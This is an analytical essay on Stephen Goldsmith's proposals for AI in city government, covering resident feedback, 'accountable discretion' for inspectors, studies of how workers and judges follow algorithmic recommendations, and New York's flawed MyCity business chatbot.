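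Boston also ran a randomized trial of Bidbot, an assistant that answers employees' questions about procurement and helps them draft documents. In August 2025 Garces called the results "really great" but said he couldn't share them yet. If the city publishes them, they will be the best evidence in this part of the program's work.

### Next Level Responsiveness

In July 2026 Goldsmith returned to the Responsive City Cycle with Christopher Swope, a writer who has worked for Bloomberg Philanthropies. In *Next Level Responsiveness*, Goldsmith and Swope (2026) keep the cycle unchanged and argue that AI strengthens almost every step. They sort feedback by how much effort it takes from residents. Phoning the city about a pothole or raising it at a meeting is high-burden. Texting a photo and letting AI identify the problem and location is low-burden. Feedback is no-burden when a camera on a city bus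 spots the pothole first, because the resident does nothing.

Cities can also use AI to get more out of high-burden feedback. New York's planning department worked with MIT on a tool that maps, groups and summarizes comments from public planning sessions, and used it for two neighborhood plans, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). No-burden feedback is harder to judge. It can include people who have no time for meetings, but they may not know that the city is listening, and they have no chance to explain what they meant.

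To interpret all this information, Goldsmith and Swope expect AI agents to query several city databases at once. In their example, an employee asks why one street has so many rat complaints, and an agent checks restaurant inspections, trash collection and street lighting for likely causes. New York's analytics office needed programmers and records from 19 agencies to do a similar analysis of dangerous housing, so agents could save a lot of work. But any flaws in the records would also affect the agent's answers. In Chicago, the number of critical violations in a neighborhood depended heavily on which inspectors worked there. An agent that didn't account for this could wrongly attribute the rats on one street to its restaurants, even if rats were just as common on another street.

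The paper's fullest example is Sugar Land, Texas, a Houston suburb of 120,000 people. Surveys on Zencity's platform showed that residents were happy with every city service except public transportation. The city then hired a company to run subsidized on-demand vans, and later surveys found satisfaction with transportation up 50 percent. When new council members questioned the $10 million investment, the city manager produced an analysis of public sentiment that showed continued support.

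People who had no public transit were plausibly pleased to get some. But there was no comparison group, such as a similar suburb without the vans, so other changes may account for part of the rise. The paper also omits the starting satisfaction rate. If satisfaction rose from 20 to 30 percent, the city gained about 12,000 satisfied residents at more than $800 each. If it rose from 40 to 60 percent, the city gained 24,000 at about half that cost each. Goldsmith and Swope say that cities can now measure satisfaction per dollar, and leave it to elected officials to decide what is worth paying. The council would need the starting rate to make that decision, and should probably also ask how many people ride the vans.

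In Bowling Green, Kentucky, 8,000 of the city's 75,000 residents answered an open-ended online question about what they wanted over the next 25 years. AI tools from Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, sorted the answers into themes. The participation rate of almost 11 percent is impressive, given that only nine percent of respondents in a national study that Goldsmith and Gardner cited in 2022 had been to a public meeting in the previous two years. The exercise was a good way to collect ideas, but the residents who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't, so it was a poor way to find out how many people support each idea.

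Oshkosh, Wisconsin, deals with part of this problem. About 10 percent of its 60,000 residents belong to a standing survey panel run by the company Polco, and the results can be weighted to match the population by age, race, neighborhood and other traits. Weighting can't correct for the possibility that panel members care more about city government than their neighbors do.

Social media is weaker evidence of what residents want. Zencity collects about 10 million posts, comments and other interactions a month related to Los Angeles city operations. A city could use them to notice a problem early, but they are not a sample of residents. A few angry people can write many posts, and some of those people may live elsewhere. In 2022 Goldsmith and Gardner noted that use of the big platforms varied little by race or geography, but the people who complain about the city on a platform may differ from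 those who use it.

Zencity appears often in this work. It helped with the workshop, its software supplied the Sugar Land results, and the 2026 paper quotes its chief executive, who has also been a guest on Goldsmith's podcast. The company also uses the Responsive City Cycle in its marketing, in *From Communications to Engagement*. These ties don't make the Sugar Land figures wrong, but a city considering the software should look for evidence from a source other than the company.

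Goldsmith and Swope cite an earlier Gallup article for the paper's claim that half of all US workers use AI daily, but that figure is almost certainly wrong. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reported from its later survey, for the third quarter of 2026, that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Goldsmith and Swope seem to have mistaken any use for daily use.

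### New tools and old processes

The difference matters for StatGPT, which depends on ordinary employees using AI in their work. Boston has offered its staff AI tools for more than two years, but Garces says most employees with access don't use them very often.

Goldsmith advises starting with a problem. On Data-Smart City Solutions' *Rethinking Government in 2026* (2025), he said that if he were mayor again, he wouldn't begin with training in generative AI. He would find, for example, a transportation official dealing with potholes that come back in the same places every year, prepare the relevant data, and then teach that official to use AI to look for the cause. Mitch Weiss, a Harvard Business School professor who helped lead the 2025 workshop, thinks governments have put too much effort into training and too little into giving people access to the tools. Boston's experience suggests that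 access alone isn't enough, and Garces now wants to build tools that need less skill to use well.

Goldsmith also warns against adding AI to a government that otherwise stays the same. He recalls that early online services ran for a while as an "e-government" parallel to the ordinary one, which he considers a mistake. He said the new tools can't be "cute things that we use on top of a legacy government". The deputy who discovers why trucks miss pickups after snow can't fix the problem if only a commissioner can change the route. So for Goldsmith, changing legacy government includes giving employees more discretion.

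## AI and the judgment of frontline city workers

Goldsmith thinks city workers have too little discretion, the authority to choose how to act in a particular case. In Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, he recalls a restaurant owner in Queens who "hollered" about a fine for leaving his mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he made pizzas. Other New Yorkers wanted more time for older people to cross a wide street, but the traffic engineering manual didn't allow it.

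Goldsmith proposes what he calls accountable discretion, in which staff get more room for judgment while technology lets others trace and review their decisions. At the pizzeria, an inspector would see on arrival that this was the first problem in an otherwise clean kitchen. She could give a warning and some advice instead of a fine, and her supervisor could check the decision later. But food at the wrong temperature was also the most common critical violation in Chicago, so a good inspector would want to know how long the cheese had been out before deciding.

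### An idea older than generative AI

Most of the proposal dates from 2014. That June, Goldsmith (2014) wrote in *Digital Transformation* that analytics could show which employees solved problems and which just followed rules, and that the problem solvers should get more discretion and more accountability. The same year, he and Susan Crawford, a law professor, published *The Responsive City*. Its chapter *Toward Responsive Cities* lists three opportunities that digital information gives city leaders, the first of which is to let employees use their "discretion and common sense".

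In *Restoring Trust in the Responsive City* (2016), Goldsmith and Craig Campbell proposed "documented exceptions." They borrowed the idea from child welfare, where a caseworker may depart from a rule if she can explain and substantiate her reasons. In their example, an inspector who found cheese slightly too warm but saw no health risk would skip the ticket and log the decision on a tablet as an exception, so that her manager could review it.

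None of this requires generative AI, though generative AI might make it much cheaper. Goldsmith explored that possibility with Juncheng Yang, a doctoral student at Harvard's design school. Their first working paper, *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (Goldsmith and Yang 2024), appeared in February 2024. It credited the concept to the 2014 book and applied it to the new tools. A second working paper followed in October. After peer review and revision, it was published in the journal *Urban Governance* as *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang 2026). The article has more real cases than the first paper and much more about what can go wrong.

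### Why AI might allow more of both

The argument starts with how hard it is to audit decisions that vary from case to case. If restaurant inspectors must fine every violation, a supervisor only has to check that each violation led to a fine. If inspectors may weigh the circumstances, they can treat two similar kitchens differently, and the supervisor has to find out why. She rarely has time, so governments that fear favoritism or corruption impose uniform rules. Goldsmith traces many of New York's rules to reformers' reaction against Tammany Hall, the political machine that once dominated the city.

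AI could make workers' decisions easier to check. Before a decision, it can bring up the restaurant's history and the relevant part of the code. Afterward, it can record who decided what and why, compare that record with many others, and pick out the few that deserve a second look. The supervisor can then let workers use their judgment, because she has a practical way to review it.

Goldsmith and Yang graph workers' discretion against accountability. A line marks the most that a city can have of both, so a city on the line has to give up some of one to get more of the other. AI moves the line outward, which lets the city have more of both. The graph has no units or data, and it shows only what is possible. A city could use the whole gain for accountability by keeping its rules as they are and watching its inspectors more closely. That may be the more likely outcome, since buying software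 is easier than changing a union contract.

Goldsmith and Yang also claim, more cautiously, that AI redistributes discretion, some to supervisors and some to the people who design the system. For example, someone has to decide how unusual an inspector's record must be before the software flags it, and that person could work for a vendor.

### What a warning rate can prove

In an example of supervision published in Vital City, Goldsmith describes an inspector who issues warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighborhoods. He thinks this calls for "a coaching conversation". A calculation with hypothetical numbers can show why it shouldn't call for more than that.

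Suppose the inspector issues 40 warnings in 100 visits, and her peers average 20. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference. If every visit had a 20 percent chance of ending in a warning, the standard deviation over 100 visits would be √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. Her total is five standard deviations above the average, and chance would produce a total that high in fewer than one in 200,000 sets of 100 visits.

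But this calculation assumes her peers all have the same underlying rate, which was far from true of Chicago's inspectors. If the peers in this example range from 5 warnings to 45, she isn't even the most extreme.

The gap also doesn't show whether she is lenient or strict. Both of these invented records contain 40 warnings:

| | Warnings | Fines | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' average | 20 | 30 | 50 |
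| The inspector, if lenient | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| The inspector, if strict | 40 | 30 | 30 |

An inspector who gives more warnings than her peers may be lenient, warning owners whom they would fine. Or she may be strict, fining as often as they do and also warning owners about small problems that they would ignore. She may also have worse restaurants to inspect. Her supervisor could send a colleague to a random sample of the same kitchens, and could also check whether the owners she warned had fixed the problem by the next visit. If most of them had, perhaps her peers are the ones who need coaching.

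Inspectors would also soon learn which rates lead to a conversation with the boss. Cautious ones would move toward the average of 20, which would then become an unwritten, uniform rule.

### Three kinds of accountability, five principles

Goldsmith and Yang distinguish between employees' "political accountability" to supervisors, "professional accountability" to colleagues and the standards of their occupation, and "participatory accountability" to residents, who can question decisions and give feedback. AI could help with each. It could let supervisors review more cases and give caseworkers suggestions that make their decisions more consistent. In Norway, municipal staff study anonymized logs from a chatbot called Kommune-Kari to learn what residents are struggling with.

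The article's examples include Brazil's environmental military police, whose commanders gained the ability to follow patrols in real time. Officers reported that they began to set priorities by what the dashboard measured, such as how often they patrolled, at the expense of their own judgment of the situation.

The article offers five principles for using AI, with many suggested measures. The table gives one for each.

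| Principle | A measure that would apply it |
|---|---|
| Employees in every role should benefit from AI | Survey who lacks skills or tools, then train people for their own jobs |
| Job rules should be able to adapt | Negotiate time-limited trials with unions that protect jobs |
| Data should be reliable and ethically managed | Audit the completeness and accuracy of existing records |
| People should have the final say | Let staff override the system without penalty and record their reasons |
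| Residents should share in oversight | Publish plain-language summaries of the AI systems in use |

### The cases behind the argument

Most of the article's evidence that people can keep their discretion when they work with software comes from three European cases. In Valencia, Spain, a tool called SALER flags possible irregularities in the regional government's purchasing. Civil servants treat the alerts as a starting point and can dismiss them. Danish job-placement caseworkers see a prediction of each client's risk of long-term unemployment, and they discuss borderline cases with each other. In the Swedish city of Mölndal, software handles routine eligibility checks for social assistance so caseworkers can spend more time with clients. Malmö used similar tools to free up time for more frequent follow-up meetings.

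These cases show that automation need not eliminate judgment, but they don't show that judgment increased. Goldsmith and Yang give no measure of discretion or accountability before and after the tools arrived. Some of the technology was also much simpler than generative AI. The Swedish systems relied partly on software that follows fixed rules and, as Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge, can't learn.

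The same cases also had problems. Danish caseworkers said the scores drew attention toward "easier" clients and away from those in greater need, and Goldsmith and Yang note similar evidence from Swiss employment offices. Valencia's inspectors had trouble understanding the model's logic and weren't sure who was responsible for the results, though elsewhere in the article Goldsmith and Yang describe the tool's output as explainable. They also cite Pruss's 2023 research on Pennsylvania courts as evidence that people may resist or selectively ignore tools they can't interpret.

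Goldsmith and Yang call their work primarily conceptual and ask other researchers to test it. They suggest surveying officials about their freedom to decide, and using records from systems such as Boston's 311 to see when staff follow or change a recommendation. They don't want to reduce accountable discretion to a score, which is reasonable, but unless researchers agree in advance on what would count as failure, almost any result could seem to fit their ideas. The records also have limits. A Dutch study cited in the article found that a monitoring system captured social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they used.

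### When inspectors could ignore the rankings

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes a pilot in a large US city that tested how restaurant inspectors use recommendations from algorithms. In February and March 2016, the city gave inspectors new lists, each mixing the inspector's own priorities with the restaurants ranked highest by two algorithms. One algorithm used only a restaurant's average number of past violations, while the other used a more complex model that included Yelp data. The city shuffled the lists and asked inspectors to work down them. It told inspectors that some restaurants came from its data team, but not that they had been selected using an algorithm.

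The restaurants the algorithms ranked highly had over 50 percent more violations, weighted by severity, than those the inspectors had chosen. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one, though the study was too small to rule out a large difference. But inspectors mostly followed their own choices, visiting 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27 percent of the complex algorithm's picks and 29 percent of the simple one's.

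When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the algorithms' recommendations, the most common explanation was distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that a recommended restaurant was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. The restaurants inspectors chose also weren't significantly more overdue for inspection and didn't have more serious violations. In the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) are slightly more favorable to the inspectors, concluding that they departed from the recommendations partly to serve other department goals, but without substantially improving on those goals overall.

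The study covers one department for eight weeks, and nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. It looks at where inspectors went, not what they did once there. Still, it suggests that better information doesn't lead to better decisions if people feel free to set it aside. It also supports having inspectors record their reasons at the time. If an inspector had been required to enter "too far" before skipping a restaurant, a supervisor could have checked the distance on a map.

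Research on bail decisions suggests a way to choose who should have more discretion. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better in both accuracy and fairness. This is more consistent with Goldsmith's 2014 proposal to give more discretion to employees with good results than with a general loosening of the rules. A city would need to track how each employee's overrides turned out, which would take years in many jobs.

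The opposite failure is to approve whatever the system suggests. In another study of bail, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with judges using the recommendations to deflect blame if a defendant later committed a violent crime. Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

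Goldsmith warns about managers who "rubber-stamp" an algorithm's suggestions. He and Yang want cities to specify which decisions need a person, review their AI systems regularly and set up boards for contested cases. They concede that such safeguards can become symbolic. A human reviewer adds little if agreeing with the computer is always safer for her career.

### New York's chatbot as a test of the AI front door

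Goldsmith also wants to spare residents some of the bureaucracy. He suggests that a family opening a restaurant in the Bronx could give its information once, in any language, to an AI "front door" that would send it to every office that needs it.

New York tried something related in fall 2023, when Mayor Eric Adams's administration released a chatbot on its MyCity site to explain city rules to business owners. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes how reporters tested it the next year. Its answers wrongly indicated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, had told a panel that government can't lose people's trust "even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot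 Still Active* (2024). The city left the chatbot running and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had taken it down by early February 2026.

The chatbot's foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, an effort to put city services in one place. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the project poorly.

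The chatbot isn't a direct test of Goldsmith's idea, because it gave advice, while his front door would pass applications to the right offices. Newer AI models are also far more capable than those of 2023. But a front door would still have to identify which permits a restaurant needs, and if it misses one, the family may find out when an inspector fines them. New York's disclaimer left that risk with the business owner. It would be fairer for the city to waive the fine when someone has followed the city's advice.

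Residents also need somewhere to complain. A 2025 law required New York to create, by June 2026, an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the city's algorithms and handle complaints, much as Goldsmith and Yang recommend. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported no sign of the office, although the new budget included $1.4 million for six employees.

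### Surveillance, civil service rules and unions

Goldsmith's stated concerns about AI mostly involve how well and how fairly a city treats people. He expects poor data to produce "faster wrong answers", and he wants rules requiring cities to use AI to expose bias, not entrench it. For example, he proposes using AI to check whether fines correlate more closely with the race of business owners than with the severity of their violations.

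In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Goldsmith said that AI oversight "cannot become surveillance" and called for clear limits on monitoring, but he did not specify them. Such limits would be hard to set. For example, in their first 2024 paper, Goldsmith and Yang suggested that AI could check recordings of employees' conversations with the public for neutral language. That could catch an official who is rude to immigrants, but many employees would call it surveillance. The 2026 article acknowledges that monitoring can narrow professional judgment and make staff distrust the technology. It cites legal professionals who obscured data and dragged their feet to avoid algorithmic oversight. In response, Goldsmith and Yang mainly propose balancing oversight with professional autonomy and involving frontline staff in designing the tools, as the Swedish cities did.

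A mayor who wanted to give inspectors more discretion would face several obstacles. State and local laws govern civil service procedures, and decades of litigation have added to them. Many job descriptions leave out work such as overseeing data, and union contracts can restrict who takes on new duties. Goldsmith wants mayors who get on well with unions to start negotiating now and promise that people will remain involved at every decision point. He also thinks the added discretion would help cities recruit younger workers who are comfortable with technology.

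Unions have reason to hesitate. Goldsmith himself writes that they negotiated many work rules to protect members from abusive supervisors, and he is asking them to loosen those rules just as supervisors gain a much closer view of everyone's work. A union might accept a trial more readily if managers agreed not to use the new records for discipline while it lasted. The city would lose some accountability, but inspectors would have less reason to be overly cautious, and the city could learn what they do with more discretion.
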